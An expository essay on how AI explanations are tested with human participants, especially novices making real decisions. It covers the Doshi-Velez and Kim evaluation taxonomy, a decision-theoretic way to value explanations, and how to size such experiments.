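# Testing AI Explanations with Novices Making Real Decisions

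## AI explanations and the three ways of testing them

An AI explanation is information shown alongside an AI system's output to tell a person why the system gave that output. For example, a loan officer might see which entries in an application raised a risk score, or a doctor might see which region of a scan led a program to flag a possible tumour. Developers usually justify explanations by arguing that people who can see the grounds for a recommendation should be better at telling when to follow it. One way to test this is to have people without professional training in the field (novices, or lay participants) make decisions with the AI's help and count how many they get right.

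Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an experiment of this sort with photographs of meals. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Participants looked at 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each plate's nutrients. In the main version, an AI recommended an answer, which participants could follow or ignore, and gave a reason. For half of the plates, the reason was four other meals the AI had classed as similar, with a note on whether those meals reached the threshold. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

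The researchers scripted the recommendations rather than using a working AI, and made a quarter of them wrong. In one case, the simulated AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who compared the photograph with the four "similar" meals might have noticed the error.

### What an explanation can look like

The most common form of explanation in tests with people is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review of 73 user studies, found feature attribution in 44 of them. The scores might appear as a coloured patch over the melted cheese in a photograph of a meal, or as a bar beside each entry on a loan application. LIME and SHAP, the two methods that come up most often in this literature, calculate these scores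 differently. LIME fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to a given case, then takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to assign scores that, added to a baseline prediction, equal the model's prediction for the case.

Explanations by example present other cases, which may be near neighbours of the case at hand, typical members of a category, or the training examples that most influenced the output. The four comparison meals are explanations of this kind. Rules, such as "fried food with a creamy sauce counts as high in fat", state the conditions that lead to an output. They can explain a single answer or summarise how a model behaves in general. Buçinca and colleagues described their ingredient list as rule-based because the participant reasons from general facts about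 ingredients to the particular plate, though it also looks much like a list of the features the system detected.

A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the cream cheese, the system would answer no. This suits people who want a different result next time, if they can make the change. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) contrasts reducing one's debt, which a person can do, with reducing one's age by ten years.

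Language models have added a form of explanation, reasons written in a few sentences of ordinary prose. These are often the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes while working towards an answer. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count them among current explanation methods, along with several techniques for inspecting a network's internal workings. In their survey of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internals in terms of concepts a human would recognise, and only 18% with feature attribution. People who build new methods therefore work less on feature attribution, the form used most in tests with people, than on concept-based explanations.

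### The taxonomy of 2017

The usual terms for testing any of these come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that earlier evaluation relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in how close they are to actual use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* is an experiment inside a real application. If a system is for diagnosing a particular disease, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the experimenter measures whether the explanation improves the result, for example by helping them catch more errors or by reducing discrimination. Other examples in the paper are a visualisation for correcting segmented microscope images and a homework-hint system that researchers judge by how well students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a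 reduced version in which domain experts do a simpler or partial task, since this saves time and more experts will agree to take part. In both versions they want a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations produced by humans help other humans with the same task. They acknowledge that these experiments are difficult and expensive, but the experiments directly test what the system is for, so success is strong evidence that the explanations help.

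*Human-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with people on a simplified task that tries to preserve the essence of the application. Lay people can take part, so the experiment is cheaper and can draw on a larger pool of participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it for general questions about the quality of explanations. To learn which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, for instance, an experimenter might invent an abstract task and hold its overall complexity fixed. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they would see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they would say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. With the plate of food, forward simulation means answering the question "What will the AI decide?", and a participant who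 predicts the AI's answer is marked correct even if that answer is wrong.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no participants. A formal measure stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Many researchers measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a common procedure that deletes the highest-scoring features from the input step by step and tracks how fast the model's accuracy falls. A formal measure avoids the time, money and ethics approval that even a modest study with people requires. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly for kinds of model, or measures, that experiments with people have already validated. They also allow it for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.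 The earlier validation is important because a low feature count is evidence of a benefit to users only if studies with users have shown that fewer features help.

Mucsányi and colleagues note that evaluations become both more costly and closer to human needs from the functional level to the applied one. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the type of evaluation should match the claim, so application-grounded tests are not always necessary. Formal measures are enough for a paper on a better way of optimising sparse models, but a method meant to help in a particular application should be tested in that application, or at least with people on a closely related task. They also leave open which factors a simplified task has to keep if its results are to carry over to the real one, and much of the later argument about novices depends on that question.

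Most researchers stay at the functional level. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review their 617 papers, all from three large machine-learning conferences. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. When the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, 88% matched their own. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure for human testing in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of 18,254 papers, 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people.

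That 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because Suh and colleagues examined only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms left out the common phrase "user study". They reply, fairly, that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%, which is close to the figure from the machine-learning conferences. Their remarks on the 128 papers may matter more than the count. Many of the studies recruited college students, some relied on two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Many just asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable.

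### Who takes part and what they do

Doshi-Velez and Kim's headings distinguish application-grounded evaluation, which uses real tasks, from human-grounded evaluation, which uses simplified ones. In their examples, the participants differ too. All the experiments they list as application-grounded use domain experts, who make the decision in question as part of their work, while lay people appear only in human-grounded evaluation. It helps to consider the task and the participants separately.

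| | Simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain expert** | A physician highlights the words that mark an article as medical | A fraud analyst approves or declines payments to an online shop |
| **Novice** | An online worker predicts what the AI will answer about a plate of food | An online worker decides, with the AI's help, whether the plate is high in fat |

Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants, so it falls outside the grid. The 2017 labels cover three of the four cells. Tests with experts are application-grounded, whether they use the real task or a simpler or partial version of it, and tests with novices on simplified tasks are human-grounded. Tests with novices making real decisions have no obvious label. They are still attractive to experimenters because novices are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and because these tests measure whether decisions are correct,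 which is the sort of outcome the explanation is supposed to improve.

Even the physician example in the table is an awkward fit. It comes from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018), which describes human-grounded evaluation as generally involving non-expert users and simplified tasks. For the text half of the benchmark, though, two physicians and two electrical engineers marked the words that indicated an article's topic. For the image half, ten people without special expertise outlined the part of a picture that made its object recognisable. Mohseni and Ragan then compared the machine's explanations with those markings. No participant saw an AI's explanation or made a decision with an AI's help.

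The difference between novices and experts is a matter of degree. The participants in *Describe or Direct?*, an experiment on AI-generated staff rosters for medical imaging departments, were final-year medical imaging students. They knew how a clinic runs, but the study treats them as novices because they had no formal experience of drawing up rosters. For *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) recruited participants online, the usual way to find novices, but chose people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal functions. These participants, whom the paper calls experts, checked statements against non-disclosure agreements.

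In a real decision task, as these experiments use the term, participants answer a question about the world that has a known right answer, and they are free to use the AI or ignore it. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think the task should also connect to an application in which people seek a model's output and act on it, use inputs that could actually occur, and either take people notable effort or be one they do badly. They also want a model good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it could work alone.

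Of 53 English-language text datasets used in research on explanations, 17 met the conditions on application, inputs and effort, and only four of those also involved more than trivial risk and had clean data. A popular set of common-sense questions failed because people don't need a computer to answer questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. A set of laptop reviews failed because the reviews average 15 words, so readers can judge their tone without help. The food task meets these conditions better, because people might want such advice and participants without any AI got fewer than half of the plates right.

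### One experiment, several labels

Buçinca and colleagues classed their own food-decision task as application-grounded because they think the category should cover a system's intended users, who are "not necessarily experts". A nutrition aid is meant for the general public, so members of the public should test it rather than dietitians. The 2017 paper's homework-hint system gives this reading some support, since its users are students. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues reach a similar result by requiring only a realistic task with human participants.

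Other authors classify a test by its participants. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* equates human-grounded evaluation with lay people and application-grounded evaluation with domain experts, regardless of the task. *Describe or Direct?* calls its design human-grounded because the experiment was simplified and needed no deployed system, although it describes the rostering tasks as realistic. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* ties human-grounded evaluation to simplified or abstract tasks and adds that the participants are often not the intended users. This leaves unclear how to classify a study with only one of those features.

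The strictest standard comes from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024). To establish that an explanation method is useful in the real world, they require four things together:

- **A real task.** Participants do what people do in deployment, and the score reflects what the organisation is trying to achieve, which may not be plain accuracy.
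- **Real data.** The cases come from the application itself, with its complications intact.
- **Real users.** The participants have domain expertise and perform the task in the real world.
- **A robust inference strategy.** The study has enough cases for statistical power, comparison groups that isolate what the explanation adds, and an analysis that takes proper account of uncertainty.

Their 2020 paper had listed only the task, the data and a well-defined study with real users. Otherwise realistic studies tend to fall short on the fourth item. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study in which five anaesthetists tried to foresee dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. It compared doctors who had both the AI's prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither. The doctors did better with the system, but the prediction alone might explain all of the improvement. To show that the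 explanation helped, a study needs an AI-only arm, a comparison group that sees the recommendation without the explanation.

The food experiment fails this standard because of its users, and Amarasinghe and colleagues list it among studies that rely on "readily available proxy users". They also criticize an experiment by Bansal and colleagues because its participants lacked domain expertise and because they consider one of its tasks, answering questions from the LSAT (the American law-school admission test), unrealistic. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, however, classify the same experiment as application-grounded.

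The case for requiring experts is strongest when people need expertise to use an explanation. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that results depend on how predictions, explanations and the user's knowledge of the domain interact, so we learn little about practice from testing inexperienced users from Mechanical Turk. That seems right for card fraud, which they studied in later experiments. Unlike an online worker, an analyst who reads that a delivery address raised the risk score knows how often honest customers send gifts.

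The argument applies much less clearly to a nutrition aid. Both camps want tests with the intended users, but they disagree about whether those users must be experts. The 2020 paper lists, among the uses of explanations, helping people affected by a decision to contest it or get a better one next time, and those people will often be laymen. On the other hand, Buçinca and colleagues used scripted recommendations rather than a deployed nutrition aid, and the answers did not affect what anyone ate. The review of 73 user studies has a similar category, the "playground application", which has no real intended users, and it does not count such studies as application-grounded. It counts 36 of the 73 as application-grounded, including 12 of the 16 in healthcare. A reviewer who followed Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues and considered only the realism of the task could reach a different total from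 the same papers.

From here on, *application-grounded evaluation* means testing an explanation within its intended application, usually with domain experts doing their own task. *Human-grounded evaluation* means testing it with people, usually novices, on a simpler task that keeps the essence of the application. Experiments with novices making real decisions are described in those words and given neither label, because the conclusions they can support depend on both the participants and the task, and a single label would hide one of the two.

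The term "proxy task" can also cause confusion because papers use it in two senses. In the 2017 paper, a proxy task is part of functionally-grounded evaluation and involves no humans. Buçinca and colleagues use the term for an experiment in which people predict the AI's answer, as does the preprint of *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). The newer sense has not replaced the older one, which Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used in 2024. A warning that proxy tasks mislead may therefore be about formal measures or about experiments with hundreds of participants. The unambiguous name for a task in which people predict an AI's output is a *simulation task*.

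## What an explanation can add to a decision in theory

Counting correct decisions can show that an explanation helped, but not how much it could have helped. If participants get 76% of cases right with an AI's advice and 78% once they also see an explanation, the extra 2 points might be nearly all the possible gain or a small fraction of it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) offer a way to tell which, using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a stated task. Most of the definitions appear in an earlier version of the paper by Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025).

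### A decision task and its two reference scores

A decision problem starts with a set of actions, *A*, and a set of states of the world, *S*, exactly one of which is true. A utility function, u(a, s), scores action *a* when the state is *s*. A prior, p(s), gives the probability of each state before the person sees anything about the case.

The person then receives signals (*V*), which are everything they can see before choosing. With an AI assistant, these are usually the features of the case (*X*), the model's prediction (*Ŷ*), the explanation (*Z*) and the person's own judgement (*Ŷᴴ*). A decision task is a decision problem with a data-generating distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of signal and state.

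Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the example of booking a flight that may run late. One of their scoring rules, in cents, is:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | 50 | −100 |
| **Don't book** | −50 | 80 |

Suppose that 30% of flights run late (this figure and the forecasts below are invented). Someone who knows only that has to treat every flight alike. The best score they can average is the rational baseline:

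R(∅) = maxₐ Eₛ[u(a, s)]

Here Eₛ is the prior-weighted average over states, maxₐ means taking the action with the highest average, and ∅ means no signal. Booking every flight averages 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 cents, and booking none averages −11, so the baseline is 5.

Now suppose there is a weather forecast. Half of the flights have a clear forecast, and 10% of those run late. The other half have a stormy one, and 50% of those run late. The rational benchmark is the best average score for someone who sees the signal:

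R(V) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ Eₛ[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

For each signal *v*, an ideal reasoner uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is, then picks the action with the highest expected score. Eᵥ averages these scores over all the signals, weighted by how often each occurs. The best action is to book when the forecast is clear, which earns an average of 35 cents, and to decline when it is stormy, which earns 15. The benchmark is therefore 25 cents, and the value of the forecast's information is R(V) − R(∅) = 20 cents.

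Someone who has only the forecast can expect to earn at most 25 cents on these flights, however well they reason. Even an ideal reasoner books some flights that run late, including one in ten of those with clear forecasts. Benchmarks are therefore usually below a perfect score, and a researcher who treats 100% accuracy as attainable will overstate how badly people do.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from most explanations

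Most explanation methods take the inputs and the prediction and compute something from them, such as a set of importance scores. In symbols, *Z* is a function of *X* and *Ŷ*. Proposition 1 in the framework is that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing the true state. By Blackwell's theorem, every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbled one, whatever the prior or the stakes (restated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

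The proof applies this theorem in both directions. Anyone who has the inputs and the prediction can run the explanation method to obtain *z*, because *z* doesn't depend on the true state once *x* and *ŷ* are fixed. The package with the explanation is therefore a garbling of the package without it, and can't be worth more. The package without the explanation is also a garbling of the full package, because it can be obtained by ignoring *z*, so it can't be worth more either. The two packages are therefore worth the same.

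The same argument applies to the AI's advice. A prediction is computed from the inputs, so R(X ∪ Ŷ) = R(X), and an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees gains nothing from its prediction. Real people can still benefit from advice, just as a worked solution to an arithmetic problem helps anyone who would have got the sum wrong, even though it contains nothing that wasn't implicit in the problem. If an explanation of this kind improves decisions, it must be because people were making imperfect use of the inputs.

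Proposition 1 depends heavily on the assumption that the ideal reasoner knows the full data-generating distribution, which no participant does. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a participant could learn something from the four comparison meals about how much fat such dishes contain. The ideal reasoner would already know this, so the meals have no value under Proposition 1.

The proposition also assumes that the explanation uses only the inputs and the prediction. Random variation in how a method such as LIME samples nearby cases doesn't matter, since Blackwell's theorem allows for noise. A fact added from another source could matter, because it might carry new information about the true state.

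An explanation may add more when the person can't see all of the model's inputs. A loan officer, for example, might see only a risk score and an explanation that a missed payment raised it. The officer could not have computed that explanation, so the first half of the proof fails, and even an ideal reasoner in the officer's position might decide better with it. But the improvement would be hard to credit to explaining, because simply showing the officer the payment history might have helped as much. A fair experiment would therefore give the comparison group the same inputs.

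A doctor who has talked to a patient may have private information that is missing from the record the model used. If the doctor also sees the whole record, the explanation still adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could compute it anyway. But the private information raises the doctor's best attainable score above R(X), so a good doctor might exceed R(X). Hullman, Guo and Ustun therefore use R(X) as a ceiling only where they don't expect people to have features beyond *X*.

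Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, show how to measure the information people have that is missing from the AI's predictions. They treat the human decisions as a signal and calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing them in addition to the AI's predictions. The gain should usually be larger for experts than for novices. For example, an online worker looking at a photograph of lunch knows a lot about food in general but nothing about that lunch beyond what the photograph shows.

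### How an explanation could help someone imperfect

Hullman, Guo and Ustun describe several kinds of imperfect reasoners to show how an explanation might help. A *misinformed* agent works from an imprecise version of the inputs, perhaps because extracting everything relevant takes too much effort. An explanation can help this agent if the likely answer is easier to infer from the explanation than from the raw features. On the food task, a participant may find "cream cheese" in a list of ingredients easier to use than a white smear in a photograph.

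A *misoptimising* agent has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, for example because they lack time. This person should rely on the AI's prediction to the extent that it is likely to be correct, and an explanation may help them judge how likely that is. With LIME or SHAP, they could check whether the high-scoring features are the ones they would have considered important themselves. This check helps only if their own sense of which features matter is reasonably sound.

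An *uninformed* agent does not know how the inputs or the AI's predictions relate to the truth, and so has nothing to check an explanation against. An explanation could help such a person only if it directly states this information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

These simple models are meant for intuition, but they suggest that the choice of task matters a great deal when the participants are novices. Most adults know enough about food to check an AI's reasons on the meal task. On card fraud they would be close to the uninformed agent, so if importance scores failed to help them, that would be weak evidence of how well the same scores would work for a fraud analyst.

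### Three values of an explanation

The framework has three measures of an explanation's value. The last measure uses *B*, the average score of real people who have the explanation, and *B*₀, the average score of people who have everything except the explanation.

| Value | Definition |
|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) |
| Potential human-complementary | R(Ŷᴴ ∪ X) − R(Ŷᴴ) |
| Behavioural | B − B₀ |

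The theoretic value is the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the details of individual cases, compared with knowing only the prior. Its formula doesn't contain the explanation, *Z*, because by Proposition 1 an explanation can at best help someone extract what is already in the inputs. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this upper bound belongs to the task and stays the same when the explanation method changes. For example, a heatmap that highlights words at random would get the same theoretic value as a careful one. Researchers can therefore use the theoretic value to identify an unpromising task, but not to decide which of two methods is better.

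The human-complementary value accounts for what people can already do. Researchers first collect people's own predictions, then calculate how much an ideal reasoner who had those predictions would gain from also having the inputs. This assumes that any information people use will show up in their answers. If the gain is small, people have already extracted most of the useful information from the inputs, and an explanation can add little.

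Hullman, Guo and Ustun illustrate both measures with house prices. An estate agent estimates a home's sale price from the year it was built, the number of bedrooms and the building material, with help from a model that rates the home's condition. Knowing the features lowers the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the overall distribution of prices. If the ideal reasoner already has the human estimates, adding the features lowers the error by only 9 points, evidently because the estimates already contain much of the same information.

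Some evidence supports the complementary measure. In an online experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that an AI model with more human-complementary information improved people's decisions more than a model with less.

The behavioural value is what a randomised experiment with an AI-only arm ordinarily measures. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can be larger than the theoretic value if people without the explanation did worse than someone who ignored the details of each case and always took the best fixed action. Hullman, Guo and Ustun recommend calculating the first two values before recruiting anyone to measure the third, since a user study is expensive and pointless if nobody could improve much. The group has since used the framework to re-analyse two earlier experiments on judging written reviews.

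### Reading a gain of 2 points

In an invented task with yes-or-no answers, scored by accuracy, guessing gets 50% right and the best possible use of the inputs gets 90%. People with AI advice get 76%, and those who also get an explanation get 78%. In a second version of the task, the inputs are less informative, so the best possible score is 79%, while the other scores stay the same.

| | Informative inputs | Less informative inputs |
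|---|---|---|
| Guessing, R(∅) | 50% | 50% |
| Best use of the inputs, R(X) | 90% | 79% |
| People with AI advice, B₀ | 76% | 76% |
| People with advice and explanation, B | 78% | 78% |
| Theoretic value | 40 points | 29 points |
| Behavioural value | 2 points | 2 points |
| Room left above AI advice | 14 points | 3 points |
| Share of that room gained | 14% | 67% |

Reporting only the behavioural value would make the two tasks look the same. In the first, people with the explanation still miss 12 points' worth of available information. A better design, or training in how to read the explanation, might help them use some of it. In the second, people already get two-thirds of the possible benefit from the explanation, and a different method could add at most one more point. The first task is better for comparing explanation methods, because in the second a good method could barely outperform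 a mediocre one.

Calculating the human-complementary value also requires people's accuracy when working alone. Suppose they get 70% right, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their answers could do no better than adopt them. If people have no private information, the complementary value is 20 points on the first task and 9 on the second.

Shares like these are hard to interpret when the room for improvement is small. If the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gain on the second task ran from −1 to 5, it would include both harm from the explanation and a gain larger than the maximum available, which is impossible. The ceiling is also an estimate. Researchers calculate it from a set of cases with known answers, and with photographs or long texts almost every case is unique, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise each answer and score 100%.

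To avoid this, Hullman, Guo and Ustun group similar cases into clusters, and accept a clustering only if the ideal reasoner does about as well on held-out cases as on those used to fit it. But clustering discards detail, and they warn that participants who see the original images might therefore beat the supposed ceiling. They recommend building the user study around the clustered signals, which would be awkward for plates of food. I expect many experimenters working with images or prose to settle for a rough ceiling.

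The scoring rule can also be in doubt. For instance, doctors may consider a missed disease worse in a younger patient than in an older one. The framework then lets researchers calculate the theoretic value under a family of scoring rules and report the lowest value.

### Experiments that leave the decision undefined

These calculations need a fully specified task, and Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that many experiments don't have one. Their main concern is what researchers can legitimately learn from the results. To conclude that people decided badly, researchers must have told them enough for an ideal reasoner to work out the best decision. That means telling them:

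- which actions they can take and which states are possible;
- how their answers will be scored;
- how likely each state is and how the signals relate to it, unless the signal gives the probability of each state directly.

Researchers can cover the last item without a lecture on probability by showing a set of solved examples beforehand. They can also give feedback after each decision, but this takes many trials because people learn little from any single case.

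Their flight example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In an imagined study, participants see a flight's details and an AI's prediction of whether it will run late, and half also see an explanation. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down an on-time one. They learn that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights run late. The group with explanations follows more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

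The missing prior matters because whether participants should heed a warning depends on how common delays are. Setting aside the confidence scores that the imagined study also displays, suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights run late, a warning of lateness is correct 80% of the time and participants should heed it. If only 10% run late, just 31% of the flights with warnings will be late, and the best decision is to book anyway. A participant who believes that delays are rare and ignores the warnings is reasoning well from that belief, but the researchers may still record under-reliance.

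Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to recommended music. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of the 10 did so in only some of the conditions they compared. Another 25 did not give enough, and 4 reported too little detail to tell. Only 7 of the 39 clearly judged answers by the same rule they had used to reward them. Fourteen paid a flat fee, which doesn't show participants how to weigh one kind of error against another.

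The exact share depends on judgement. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) gave an earlier count of 6 out of 35 from the same 46 papers. Neither count comes near half, though the sample is several years old.

Experimenters sometimes defend a loose description as more realistic, since people outside the laboratory rely on their own experience and aren't given a prior. Hullman replies in the post that people's goals and beliefs in an experiment differ from those they have in life. If each participant fills the gaps differently, the researchers get a mixture of private interpretations and have no reason to think it resembles real behaviour.

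If a study relies on common knowledge to fill the gaps, as one might with food, the score partly measures how closely each participant's beliefs happen to match the researchers' dataset. Hullman, Kale and Hartline suggest asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's, then treating the task as a choice between the two. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives reference scores for that choice. The baseline is the better of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person, and the benchmark is the score of an ideal reasoner who chooses case by case.

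Researchers can still show that an explanation helped, despite the critique. If they randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, and those who see it get more answers right, the explanation caused the improvement, even if nobody mentioned a prior. Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept this. But the researchers can't conclude that the other group was biased or decided badly.

### Is an ideal reasoner the right standard for people?

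A common objection is that nobody reasons like this, so it makes little sense to measure people against someone who does. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, wanted to replace perfect rationality with a kind that suits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory that Hullman and her co-authors use, also saw the difficulty. He noted that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

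Later work includes the time and effort of thinking in the standard. In the version that *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes, a rational agent chooses which computations to carry out by weighing the expected benefit of each against the time and effort it takes. By that measure, some apparent failures in online experiments look sensible. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents, studying an explanation that raises the chance of being right from 76% to 78% is worth one cent, so a participant who skips it to finish sooner may be making the better choice.

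Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, go further, arguing that research on thinking would do better without any such standard. They say experiments can't settle which of two competing standards is right. They also think that judging people against norms has skewed research towards untrained participants and novel problems, and many experiments with novices fit this description. A commentary published alongside, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), replies that reasoning is a competence, and that the idea of competence already involves a standard.

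Hullman, Kale and Hartline answer that they don't expect people to be rational, even approximately. They use the benchmark as a fixed point from which to measure, and a researcher who rejects it should defend another with equal rigour. That is demanding, because researchers haven't agreed on a benchmark for people with limited capacity. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) notes this lack of agreement and proposes a benchmark of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to distinguish a standard from a description. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether a sum is correct, but they don't describe how children add or how to teach them.

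I find this reply convincing when the benchmark is used as a ceiling. One task had 14 points available and the other had 3, whether or not anyone could have earned them all. The objection is stronger against treating the gap as a measure of human failure, because some of those points may take more effort than they are worth. It also shows that accuracy alone can miss a benefit. An explanation that lets people reach the same 76% in half the time has helped them, but a researcher has to include time in the utility function to count that.

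A harder case arises when the utility function leaves out something the person cares about. A reader of Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. The AI's explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students who learned this would enrol out of indignation. They would score worse on expected regret, but they would be acting on their values. Hullman agreed that an account of explanations should cover such cases. The paper makes a similar concession about decisions for which past data are a poor guide, such as which unusual start-up to fund.

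## How an experiment with novices is designed

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 novices judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person looked at 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, technical details and an AI's verdict on the price. Half of the participants also saw the AI's reasons in a few sentences of prose. Independently of that, half saw two extra AI verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical details alone. The combinations of these two variations made four groups of 60.

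### Why researchers recruit novices

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on an AI. Twenty of them used novices, and the average experiment had 309 participants. The obvious reason to use novices is cost. Mishra and colleagues paid their 240 participants £2.50 each, about £600 in total, for a session with a median length of 17 minutes. Few professional car appraisers would work at that rate, and it would be hard to recruit 240 of them even for much higher pay.

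Having many participants also lets researchers randomise people rather than cases. With 240 participants, they can assign each person to one version of the AI for the whole experiment. A team with five anaesthetists would probably have to show every doctor both versions and randomise which patients came with an explanation. That design needs fewer people because it compares each doctor with themselves, but what a doctor learns from early explanations may carry over to later cases without them. This would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

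Novices also make it easier to control what participants already know. Mishra and colleagues wanted people who had bought or assessed a used car before, but excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have done too well for advice to help. Experts may also bring habits from similar software they use at work, whereas no participant had used this AI before.

In some experiments, the novices are the intended users of the AI, such as private buyers using a price-checking assistant. When novices take the place of loan officers or radiologists, the researchers assume that both groups respond to explanations in similar ways. Researchers acknowledged the use of lay people as a limitation in about half of the 22 experiments in the review.

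### How many people it takes

Suppose researchers compare two groups of *n* people, one with explanations and one without. Each person gets a score, such as the percentage of cases they judged correctly, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. If explanations raise the average score by δ, the standardised mean difference is d = δ/σ.

The measured difference between the groups varies by chance from one run of the experiment to the next, with a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a significant result 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for *n* gives:

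n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² people per group

Detecting a difference (*d*) of 0.52 takes about 58 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.09 takes about 1,940. Both values are among the average effects researchers have found by pooling past experiments. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of *d*.

In the car experiment, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so 60 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5.9 points. With the same standard deviation, detecting an improvement from 76% to 78% would take about 520 people per group.

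Giving each participant more cases can sometimes replace recruiting more people. If every participant had the same 64% chance of judging each of 16 cars correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points, slightly more than the observed spread. The participants evidently differed little in skill. With 32 cars each, the standard deviation should fall to about 8.5 points, and half as many people would be enough for the same precision. This works less well when people differ a lot in ability, and participants given too many cases eventually tire and stop reading.

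In the main result on explanations, the 120 people who saw reasons did 2.9 points better than the 120 who didn't (p = .025). But this was a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and the result would have been borderline on a two-sided test. The effect size is about *d* = 0.25, for which the formula requires roughly 240 people in each group. Experiments too small for the effect they study usually miss it, and those that find it tend to overestimate it, so the true difference is probably smaller than 2.9 points.

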